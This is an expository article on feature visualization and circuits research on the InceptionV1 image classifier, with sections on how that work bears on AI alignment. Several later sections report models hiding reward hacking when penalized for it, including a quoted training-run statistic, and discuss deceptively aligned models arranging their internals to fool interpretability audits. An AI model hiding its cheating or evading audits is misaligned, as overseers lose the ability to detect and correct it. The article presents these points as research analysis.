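# Feature visualization and early circuits research on image classifiers, and what it did for AI alignment

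## Image classifiers and the people who looked inside them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "saxophone" or "Siberian husky". For more than a decade, the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Between 2015 and 2021, a small group of researchers, first at Google and then at OpenAI, tried to find out what individual parts of one network compute. Some did this because they worried about risks from advanced AI. They created images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network, a technique they called feature visualization. They also studied the connections between parts to try to identify small algorithms, which they called circuits. Researchers who now study the insides of language models kept some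 of these ideas and dropped others.

### How a convolutional network classifies a picture

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes that grid with filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture.

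A 3×3 filter on a greyscale picture might have weights of +1 along the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 along the bottom. Over a patch with brightness 0.9 along the top and 0.1 along the bottom, the weighted sum is 2.4. Over a patch of even brightness it is 0, and over a patch that is dark above and bright below it is −2.4. The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns every negative number into 0. The result is a detector for horizontal edges that are bright above and dark below.

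A filter with its ReLU is a neuron, or unit. The number it outputs at one position is its activation there, and the full grid of its activations is a channel. A layer consists of many neurons running side by side over the same input. The next layer treats those channels as the first layer treated red, green and blue, so each of its filters has a separate small grid of weights for every channel below. In symbols, the activation of neuron *j* at position *p* is

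a_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ w_ij(d) · a_i(p + d)),

where the sum runs over all input channels *i* and all offsets *d* within the filter, and b_j is a constant, the bias. The usage of "neuron" varies a little in the literature. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, use the word for one channel at one position, which is why they speak of tens of thousands of neurons where later articles count about ten thousand in the whole network.

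Between some layers the network also shrinks the grid, usually by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). Because of this shrinking and the stacked layers, a neuron deep in the network depends on a much larger patch of the original picture, called its receptive field, than a neuron near the input does. At the end the network averages each remaining channel into a single number. A last set of weights turns those numbers into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

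The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs labelled pictures through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many times, a procedure called gradient descent. The error depends only on the labels, and no one specifies what the layers in between should detect. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues stress how surprising it is that this process produced neurons that respond to curves, since the labelled categories are so far removed from curves.

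### InceptionV1

The group did most of its work on a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions*, after it had won that year's classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. An entry was right about a picture if the correct category was among its top five guesses. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture, was wrong 6.67% of the time. A single network given one crop of each picture was wrong 10.07% of the time, which is the fairer figure for the network that interpretability researchers later studied.

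The first three layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, are ordinary convolutions. Nine "Inception modules" follow, mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs filters of several sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) in parallel branches and stacks the outputs into one layer. Large filters over hundreds of channels require a lot of computation, so each large-filter branch first reduces the number of channels with a narrow layer called a bottleneck.

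| Layer | Grid of positions | Neurons | Largest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 × 7 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 × 11 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 × 19 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 × 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 × 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 × 171 |
| mixed4b to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 528, 832 | wider than the image |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 | wider than the image |

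The input is 224 by 224 pixels. The grids and neuron counts come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the receptive fields follow from their filter sizes and step lengths. The neurons in the table add up to 5,808. The usual figure of about 10,000 presumably also includes the bottlenecks, the category scores and two auxiliary classifiers that the designers attached only for training.

A neuron's label gives its layer and channel number. For example, 3b:379 is channel 379 of layer mixed3b, a neuron that responds to curves in one orientation. It produces 28 × 28 = 784 activations for each picture, one per position. "Early vision" means the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons in total.

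Researchers chose InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, partly for its size. On its page for the Circuits project, the journal Distill called 10,000 neurons a scale "that a group effort could attack". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also said they used the network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and that they did not know why. A finding that most neurons in InceptionV1 make sense to people is therefore weaker evidence about networks in general than the same finding would be for a network picked at random.

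### Why the weights alone explain little

Anyone can download InceptionV1 and print all of its roughly 6.8 million weights, so in one sense nothing about it is hidden. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that neuroscientists would greatly value such access to a brain, because a wiring diagram shows them which neurons connect, but not how strongly or with what sign.

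The same researchers compare the weights to a compiled program, the long list of machine instructions a computer produces from readable source code. The list keeps every instruction but loses the variable names. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah used a similar picture, a page of code in which every variable has a name, such as "is_dog" or "is_wheel", but a row of question marks for its definition.

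The weights in the first layer are fairly easy to interpret. The inputs are red, green and blue, so a researcher can draw a filter as a small colour image and see that it detects, for example, a diagonal edge. In the second layer, the inputs are channels 0 to 63 of the first. A large positive weight from channel 40 means that whatever channel 40 detects excites the neuron, so a researcher has to know what channel 40 detects to interpret the weight.

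The number of connections adds to the difficulty. A curve neuron in mixed3b takes input from a 5×5 patch of all 256 channels of mixed3a, or 6,400 weights once the bottleneck is multiplied out. Researchers usually look at the largest weights and leave out the many small ones. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small ones matter.

Multiplying weights across layers can also mislead, even when every weight is known and the arithmetic is correct. Some neurons in mixed3b detect the boundaries of objects, partly by responding to a change between fine texture and smooth surface, in either direction. Depending on the picture, fine texture on the left excites these neurons through some intermediate neurons or inhibits them through others. Multiplying the weights makes these two effects cancel, so fine texture appears to have no influence when it has a strong one.

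Olah's way around the problem was to find out what the neurons respond to, then read the weights between them. The group's publications roughly follow that order, with several years on neurons before the main articles on weights. By mid-2020 Olah had reported in a talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. These figures were the team's own judgement of its understanding. In the same talk, Olah said that no human understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed fully understanding a single one as a challenge for the field.

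### From DeepDream to the Circuits thread

The idea of generating an image to activate a particular neuron predates the group. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) credit it to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman published visualizations of image classifiers, and Christian Szegedy, later the lead author of InceptionV1, and other colleagues published a study using dataset examples, which are real images that strongly activate a given neuron. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus followed with a widely read paper at a 2014 conference. Cammarata and colleagues see the first hints of curve detectors in its figures.

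The group's own story begins at Google on 18 June 2015, when two engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, and an intern, Chris Olah, published a blog post about exaggerating whatever a network detects in a picture. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) showed clouds turning into birds and hillsides filling with pagodas. It also showed images of dumbbells generated from one network, which came with muscular arms attached, so the network had apparently learned the wrong thing. Two weeks later they released the code as DeepDream, and people made a lot of strange art with it.

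The line of research behind DeepDream continued after the art, according to Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) in a Google post with the same title as the paper *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. *Feature Visualization*, published on 7 November 2017, included images for every channel of GoogLeNet, ranging from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects and whole objects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed on 6 March 2018. It combined such images with attribution, which estimates how much each neuron or region of a picture contributed to the network's answer. The Activation Atlas came out on 6 March 2019. It maps InceptionV1 by averaging many activations together and showing what the combinations represent, whereas earlier work had mostly shown individual neurons. Carter (2019) announced it from Google in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* as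 joint work with colleagues at OpenAI.

By then the centre of the work was moving to OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. All six authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and they called their group the Clarity team. Olah had begun trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh extended this work, Nick Cammarata applied it to larger circuits and to the curve detectors, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond to changes in texture. Shan Carter and Michael Petrov built much of the software. *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series that grew to nine articles, and made three claims that its authors labelled speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

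Almost all of this appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal launched on 20 March 2017 (Nielsen 2017, *Distill*). Its articles could include interactive diagrams, which suits a subject where most of the evidence is pictures. Its founders also wanted academic credit for explanations and interactive work that ordinary journals did not count. Distill's home page links transparency to the ability to "safely control" machine learning. The journal stopped in July 2021. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill 2021) explained that the volunteer editors had burned out, after sometimes spending more than 50 hours improving a single submission, and no longer believed a journal was the right vehicle.

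Olah and Carter were Distill's founding editors, so the group was publishing in a journal that its own members ran. The editors knew that critics saw this as a kind of corruption, and they defended it. Someone else had served as editor for *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and three reviewers had assessed each article. The process for the Circuits thread was looser. Distill described the thread's contents as early-stage exploratory research, and previous authors in the thread decided which new articles to include. The thread's findings therefore had less outside scrutiny before publication than readers would expect from a journal, which makes the tests that other people ran afterwards more important.

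Researchers have since gone back to the same network with sparse autoencoders, a newer technique that others had developed on language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) and Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) both use it.

### What "relevant to alignment" could mean

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist yet. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, can't plan, converse or act. People disagree about whether researchers could do useful alignment science on models from before 2019 or had to wait for systems closer to the dangerous kind. Whether studying InceptionV1 taught anyone something useful for alignment bears on that disagreement, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as relevant.

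One possible standard for judging what this research did for alignment is whether it showed that AI systems can fail in harmful ways, or explained why they do. InceptionV1 has no hidden aims to find, but studying it could still reveal how networks store information, and that might show how hard it would be to detect hidden aims in a larger system.

A method can also count as alignment research if people later use it on systems that could do serious damage. It is fairly easy to check whether anyone has used the method, or a recognisable later version of it, on such a system, and whether doing so revealed something that simpler tests had missed.

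The loosest standard credits the early research if later work depends on an idea first stated for image classifiers, or on researchers who learned to do interpretability by studying them. Citations and careers are easy to trace, but they don't show whether someone working directly on language models would have had the same idea a year or two later. Anyone who defends the early research only by its influence has to address that possibility.

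## Why researchers concerned with AI risk studied image classifiers

InceptionV1 was not dangerous by itself, so any safety benefit from studying it had to come later, from what people could do with more capable systems. Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI, had a fairly detailed view of how that might happen but had published little of it. Evan Hubinger (2019), an AI safety researcher, wrote it up in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly anything a person can.) Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Olah credited the new ideas to a wider circle around the journal Distill, and added that not everyone in it would agree with him about safety.

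### Four uses for interpretability

Hubinger lists four uses in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers would examine it with every tool they had. If it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. One such danger is a proxy, a goal or rule that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it afterwards. Ordinary tests can miss a proxy because testers only try the cases they think of. The Clarity team wanted tools that would find such faults reliably, and practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher altered a network and another tried to identify the change by examining the network's internals.

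Auditing could help even if researchers never understood a whole system. In a 2021 interview, Olah said they might still understand one part, such as the part that reasons about people, well enough to tell whether the system was manipulating someone. If that failed too, they might use their tools to find some of the problems. Even if the tools were too weak to establish that a final system was safe, researchers could still use them to measure how common problems were becoming as systems grew.

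The forum post *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021) uses a process of elimination to argue for auditing models. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them, but they can't guarantee that they have found them all. Formal verification would require them to describe the whole space of possible inputs in advance. That leaves looking inside the model, though the post admits that this is "in no way a proof". In its example, developers inspect an AI meant to run a paperclip factory, find that it has been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to use it. A commenter answered that a capable system could work out how to build a weapon from harmless-looking pieces of knowledge after the audit. This objection is serious because it applies even if the audit correctly identifies everything in the network.

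The next benefit Olah hoped for was more deliberate design. Machine learning researchers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping whatever raises a benchmark score. With better tools, they might understand why a model works and therefore when it will fail. Olah also hoped that norms would change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no problem with building a bigger one the same way. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis. Olah wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists to this work because they already knew how to trace circuits and pathways.

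Interpretability could also change what training rewards. Training usually scores a model only on its answers, but with good enough tools, people could also score how it reached them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had proposed this in 2018 for cases where a model's faulty reasoning rarely produces a visibly bad answer during training. The Clarity team was working on "model diffing", a way to compare two models concept by concept, and Hubinger suggested using it to follow how a model changes as it trains.

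The 2018 proposal came with a warning that training a model to look right in the interface "may lead to the model fooling us". Suppose training adds a penalty whenever the interface shows the model using a forbidden shortcut. Training can reduce that penalty by removing the shortcut or by changing how the model computes it so that the interface no longer detects it. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the total error, and because the shortcut still helps with the task, hiding it can lower the error more than removing it. Google saw something similar in a small training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of the model's cheating that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*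 (2026).

The last use was the most speculative. Nick Cammarata had coined the name "microscope AI" for a model that people train to predict data and then examine for what it learned, without ever letting it act. Hubinger's example is Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but someone using it as microscope AI would study its weights for the knowledge of languages stored there. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought such a model would be safer because it would not work out the consequences of its own outputs, and so could not choose them to manipulate anyone. But the model would still have to be trained, and Byrnes wasn't sure that a safe training process existed.

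Olah agreed that systems that act would probably outcompete microscopes, and mostly bet on the other uses. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, used Go as a test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from their internals.

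### Whether stronger models would be easier to understand

Most of these uses depend on interpretability still working on systems far more capable than InceptionV1. Olah thought it might work better on them, at least up to a point, and drew a curve showing how easily people can interpret models as the models become more capable. The curve starts high, with models such as linear regression, where each coefficient has a plain meaning. It then drops, because mid-sized models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. It rises again as models approach human-level ability and their concepts become crisper. Beyond that level it falls, because the concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

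Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier. This comparison is weak evidence for a trend that has to continue up to human-level AI, especially since the two networks also differ in design. Other researchers later tested the trend by measuring interpretability in vision models of different sizes. When asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation", but he expected that people could learn its concepts with effort. Hubinger thought the curve might not fall at the end if people had AI systems to help them interpret networks.

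Filan's review points out that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand and still store them in a way that makes them hard to find. People easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists can't read most of them off a brain's wiring. So even if Olah was right about the concepts, the tools might fail to find them.

If the curve is right, InceptionV1 was a sensible place to begin, since tools that worked on it should have worked better on stronger models for some time. A tiny network would have been a worse choice because its concepts would be more confused. Olah counted visualizing very small networks among the dead ends of his first three or so years in the field.

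### Translating a network into code

Olah also believed that people could eventually translate an entire network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought his belief that such strong interpretability was possible was one of the biggest differences between him and many other people in AI safety. Most interpretability research at the time tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases, while Olah proposed inspecting every neuron, however much work that took.

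Wei Dai, a commenter on Hubinger's post, asked for a definition of "faithful". Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that exact equality was nearly impossible because computers round their arithmetic. His working standard was that the translation could replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. The translator could round weights and delete any that made no difference to accuracy, but the Clarity team did not want an approximation that was merely easier to understand.

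Goh's standard rules out a simplified account of the network, but it is still loose, because two programs with the same accuracy on a test set can make different mistakes on it or behave differently on other pictures. The rare differences might be the ones that matter for auditing.

Wei Dai asked whether a toy network of 100 neurons would make a good first test. Goh replied that the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model". By 2021, the largest circuit the researchers had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, more than a million times as many. Olah called this the main weakness of the approach but thought recurring patterns might narrow the gap. When researchers later turned to language models, they had to decide how much of the goal to keep.

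### How far safety was the motive

Olah was thinking about AI risk before most of this work appeared. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read paper about accidents that machine learning systems might cause. The proposal to train models on their reasoning, and the warning that came with it, appeared in an interpretability article about 20 months before Hubinger's post, so Olah did not invent the safety argument to justify research he had already done.

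The group's main articles justify the work differently, though. *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* contain no argument about AI risk. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, and making claims about small parts of it that an experiment could refute. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with its reasons for the work, which are to gain confidence in how networks will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced it on Google's blog, they presented the research as an attempt to answer "how do neural networks do what they do?"

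Olah and his colleagues had other interests too. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who influenced the microscope idea, had written about using AI to extend human thinking. Olah, who had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks for almost seven years, wrote in a comment on Hubinger's post that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". In the 2021 interview, he said he could imagine a future in which AI was safe but people no longer understood the world they lived in, which he would find sad.

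Olah's curiosity about networks and his concern for safety were connected. He said in the same interview that he had no confident view of what the safety problem looked like and had often been wrong about it. He thought that theorizing in advance could easily lead people astray, and preferred to study real systems. On that view, basic science on image classifiers is a reasonable way to work on safety. But almost any discovery about networks then seems to count as safety work, which makes it hard to say what failure would be. Safety was a real motive for Olah and probably for some of his colleagues, but the articles would have looked much the same without it.

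### A classifier has no goals

Many people in AI safety worry most about systems that pursue goals, and InceptionV1 doesn't pursue any. *Transparency and AGI safety* explains the difference in terms of reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect which situations it meets next. Training can therefore reward a long sequence of actions that leads to a valuable outcome. Training a classifier is a special case in which the model gives one answer, receives a fixed reward if the answer is right, and then moves to a new random situation. InceptionV1's answer about a saxophone has no effect on the next picture, so its training never rewards planning.

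Olah agreed that reinforcement learning agents could cause a much wider range of accidents than classifiers. He had also heard many times that "models with X are different", where X might be planning, recurrence, language or size, and he called this "a pretty reasonable concern". But he replied that in 2013 hardly anyone expected researchers to get this far with vision models, and many thought really understanding them was impossible. He suspected that critics were raising the standard now that researchers had made this progress.

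That reply has some force as an argument that interpretability is possible, but it does less to show that the findings are relevant. Researchers can know how a network assembles a dog detector from detectors for fur and snouts without knowing what a goal would look like in the weights. A commenter on *Transparency and AGI safety* argued that transparency tools were of limited use until alignment researchers knew what to look for, and cited Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as someone who knew the area fairly well and was less interested in it. Filan had a more practical doubt, that inspecting weights and neurons by hand would scale.

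A better argument for starting with classifiers is that the methods took years to develop. DeepDream came out in 2015, and Olah said he then needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. Researchers who waited for dangerous systems before starting this work might not have that much time. But the argument only works if the methods carry over to those systems, and in 2019 nobody could know whether they would. *Transparency and AGI safety* recommends trying them on language models and reinforcement learning agents next.

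### Whether it would speed up AI

If deliberate design worked, it would also help companies build more capable systems sooner. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted this drawback and expected the benefits to outweigh it. Olah thought that if designers who understood their models could beat automated trial and error, progress would speed up, but researchers would also shift towards building systems they understood. If they couldn't, interpretability would lose this benefit but do little harm, and researchers could still use it for auditing.

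One commenter, Raemon, worried that people might understand enough to build a general AI but too little to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so staying ignorant was unlikely to prevent people from building it. Byrnes argued that understanding what a trained network has learned is good for safety, while understanding why a certain design trains well mostly helps capabilities.

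Olah answered that many people expected the first kind of understanding to produce the second. For example, InceptionV1's neurons for detecting three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that a designer who wanted a better sense of shape could add neurons there. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers, tried a dozen other changes, and produced a much better network. Olah took this as evidence that interpretability was not yet speeding anything up. It is also evidence against deliberate design, his second most important use. When he asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, almost all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that once interpretability could provide this, the field would grow quickly and would also start to help capabilities.

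### Deceptive models

Hubinger says his case for auditing applies as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. That leaves out the outcome many safety researchers fear most, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves some other goal of its own. Such a model might arrange its internals so that an auditor sees nothing wrong.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) quotes a later argument by Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at all, so there may also be nothing for an auditor to find. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan for seizing it, though it might still do so when the chance came. Segerie concluded that auditing for deception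 was out of reach. He cited Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, on which only the top two would help against deception, and judged that the field had reached the second level. Hubinger replied that he thought Segerie's preferred methods looked even harder.

### Segerie's critique

Segerie argued more broadly that almost anything people hoped to do for safety with interpretability would be easier without it. He thought that if a company announced it had found deception in a language model, it would probably have found it through ordinary prompting. He expected early human-level systems to need written reasoning to carry out complicated plans, and thought that text would be easier to monitor than the activations. The 2018 warning applies to this alternative too, because developers who penalize what a model writes may teach it to write something else.

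Segerie's arguments targeted language models rather than small networks, but two of them apply directly to image classifiers. One concerns "enumerative safety", the hope of listing every feature in a network and checking for dangerous ones. If a visualization of a channel looks like a gun, the network might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognizing guns. Segerie thought danger came from how parts combine and interact with the world, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal it. The Clarity team did study combinations, but Segerie considered listing circuits the same approach with larger parts.

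Segerie also wrote that several groups had built programs to automatically label the neurons of vision models, but that their work had not changed how anyone makes vision systems more robust or less risky in practice. This is probably his best evidence against the early research, because it concerns the kind of model that research studied. It doesn't settle whether the same methods would be useful on other kinds of model.

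Segerie also thought the field was attracting too many newcomers. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about interpretability. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under Segerie's post that new science shouldn't be judged by whether people can name its uses in advance. He said nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying the planets. Segerie answered that the same defence would excuse any research programme, and that people still had to compare the actual difficulties. He later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible to him than it had in 2023, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models through their activations. He still stood by the post's view of what the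 field should prioritize.

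## Creating images that activate a chosen neuron

In training, the pictures stay fixed and the program adjusts the weights. In feature visualization, the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts a picture. It starts from random noise, runs the noise through the network and records the activation of a chosen neuron. For each pixel, it works out whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower that activation, then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. With an image x, an activation a(x) and a small step size η, each step is

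x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x.

This method is gradient ascent, also called activation maximization when it is used on neurons. It needs no new mathematics, because the calculation that gives the derivatives for the weights in training also gives them for the pixels. It may not find the image with the highest possible activation, since it can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the activation.

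*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles. They had to try pictures until one worked, whereas researchers studying an artificial network can compute a picture that activates the neuron they choose.

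Researchers could also search a dataset for the real images that activate the neuron most. But if the top image shows a bird on a branch, it isn't clear whether the neuron responds to the bird or to the branch. Gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation, so it can separate the two. It can also reveal what the top images leave out. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a neuron whose nine most activating images contained dog faces and no flowers. The neuron also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of the researchers' webcam, and the optimized images partly showed this.

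### What to maximize

The same procedure works for any quantity the program can differentiate. In the table, a_j(p) is the activation of neuron *j* at position *p*, and s_k is the network's score for category *k*.

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| A neuron at one position | a_j(p) |
| A whole channel | Σ_p a_j(p) |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ_j Σ_p a_j(p)² |
| A category's score | s_k |
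| A category's probability | exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m) |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. Researchers can also minimize an activation if they measure it before ReLU removes the negative values. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows the results of maximizing and minimizing the activation of neuron 484 in layer mixed4d of InceptionV1. Wheels activate the neuron most, and something with eyes gives it a negative value.

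DeepDream's objective squares each activation, which explains the odd pictures. The derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so a neuron with activation 3 has three times as much effect on the pixels as an equally sensitive neuron with activation 1, and a neuron at 0 has no effect. If a cloud slightly activates a neuron for birds, the next step makes the cloud more birdlike, which activates the neuron more. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, while higher layers produced whole objects. These pictures give a rough idea of what a layer detects, but they don't identify what any one neuron does.

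The last row of the table is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Several groups found that maximizing a probability gave worse images than maximizing the score. One explanation is that the program can make "saxophone" more probable by lowering the scores of the other 999 categories, without drawing anything like a saxophone. Another is that the optimization is harder. Writing P_k for the probability, its derivative is

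∂P_k/∂x = P_k · (∂s_k/∂x − Σ_m P_m · ∂s_m/∂x).

On a noise image P_k might be about 1/1,000, which makes the first steps tiny. Maximizing the logarithm of P_k removes that multiplier. Nguyen and colleagues report that this worked well, but *Feature Visualization* found it no better than maximizing P_k itself. Raw scores also don't pick out what is special about a category. An image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala", a similar-looking antelope.

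### Why the first results were noise

Erhan and colleagues' 2009 method put almost no constraint on the image. Without constraints, the method tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but shows no recognizable object. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a network classified a square of coloured static as a bell pepper. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman added a penalty on large pixel values, which gave faintly recognizable images of a network's categories.

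This noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a network classified a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after changes that people could hardly see. Both kinds of image are calculated in much the same way, except that an attacker starts from a photograph and raises the score of a wrong category.

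Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A 224 by 224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of them by 0.01 changes a score by 0.0001, and the network is roughly linear over that range, then changing all of them by 0.01 in the right directions changes the score by about 15.

That doesn't explain why the changes form fine patterns rather than smooth ones. *Feature Visualization* points to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. With max pooling, only the largest activation in each neighbourhood affects the output, so the derivative can be large at one position and zero next to it. Passing the gradient back through several such layers gives it a checkerboard pattern.

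Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested another cause of the noise. In the first layer of the networks they studied, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. The second layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to use both kinds of information. Those larger weights would also multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels, so gradient ascent would change fine detail too much. The two causes are compatible, and *Feature Visualization* also describes the noise as not fully understood.

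### Three ways to suppress it

The most direct remedy is to penalize fine detail. The program can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), or blur the picture slightly as it goes. Yosinski and colleagues wrote the second approach as

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x),

where r is any operation that tidies the picture. They combined blurring with three others: shrinking all pixel values, setting faint pixels to zero, and setting pixels that contribute little to the activation to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four after looking at the images. So they partly selected for what looked good to people, which isn't always what the neuron responds to. The penalties themselves also have a cost. Edges are fine detail too, so blurring removes real features along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving its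 strong edges, helps a little.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture by a small random amount before each step. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses much of its effect when the picture moves, but a dog's ear still looks like a dog's ear. DeepDream introduced the random shifts, known as jitter. Even small transformations work well, especially when combined with some control over fine detail, but transformations that are too large hide a neuron's real sensitivity to angle or size.

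Neither remedy makes the whole picture coherent. Images for "bell pepper" often contained several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned to detect only shiny green skin, or gradient ascent may have added more patches of skin because that is easier than arranging one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell from the images which explanation was right.

Their own remedy, which Nguyen, Yosinski, Clune and others published in 2016, was a learned prior, meaning a model of what pictures usually look like. They trained a second network, the generator G, to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The program then adjusts the code and leaves the drawing to the generator:

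h ← h + η · ∂a(G(h))/∂h.

The images were far more realistic, with natural colours and whole objects, but nobody can be sure which parts of a picture reflect the neuron and which come from the generator. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The generator had learned from normal photographs, but the images it produced for this classifier had swapped colours, so it doesn't impose everything it learned. It could still impose shapes, for example by drawing a plausible dog for a neuron that responds only to fur. The images also resembled the real photographs that activated each neuron most, which reduces the advantage over searching a dataset.

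The method revealed a fault in an image-captioning program. When researchers optimized images for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the program's caption still mentioned a bird.

Nguyen and colleagues describe all these remedies with one formula. Each step adds a push towards the chosen neuron or category, a push towards images that are probable in general (the prior), and sometimes a little random noise for variety. Leaving out the prior treats every image, including static, as equally probable. A weak prior still produces images that the network would never receive in use, but strengthening it brings the results close to what a dataset search would find, with the same risk of misleading correlations.

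### Changing the coordinates

The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was a way to reduce the noise without penalizing it. In 2016, Mordvintsev had found that evening out the coarse and fine parts of the gradient greatly improved the images. Olah recognized this as preconditioning, a standard technique of optimizing the same quantity in different coordinates.

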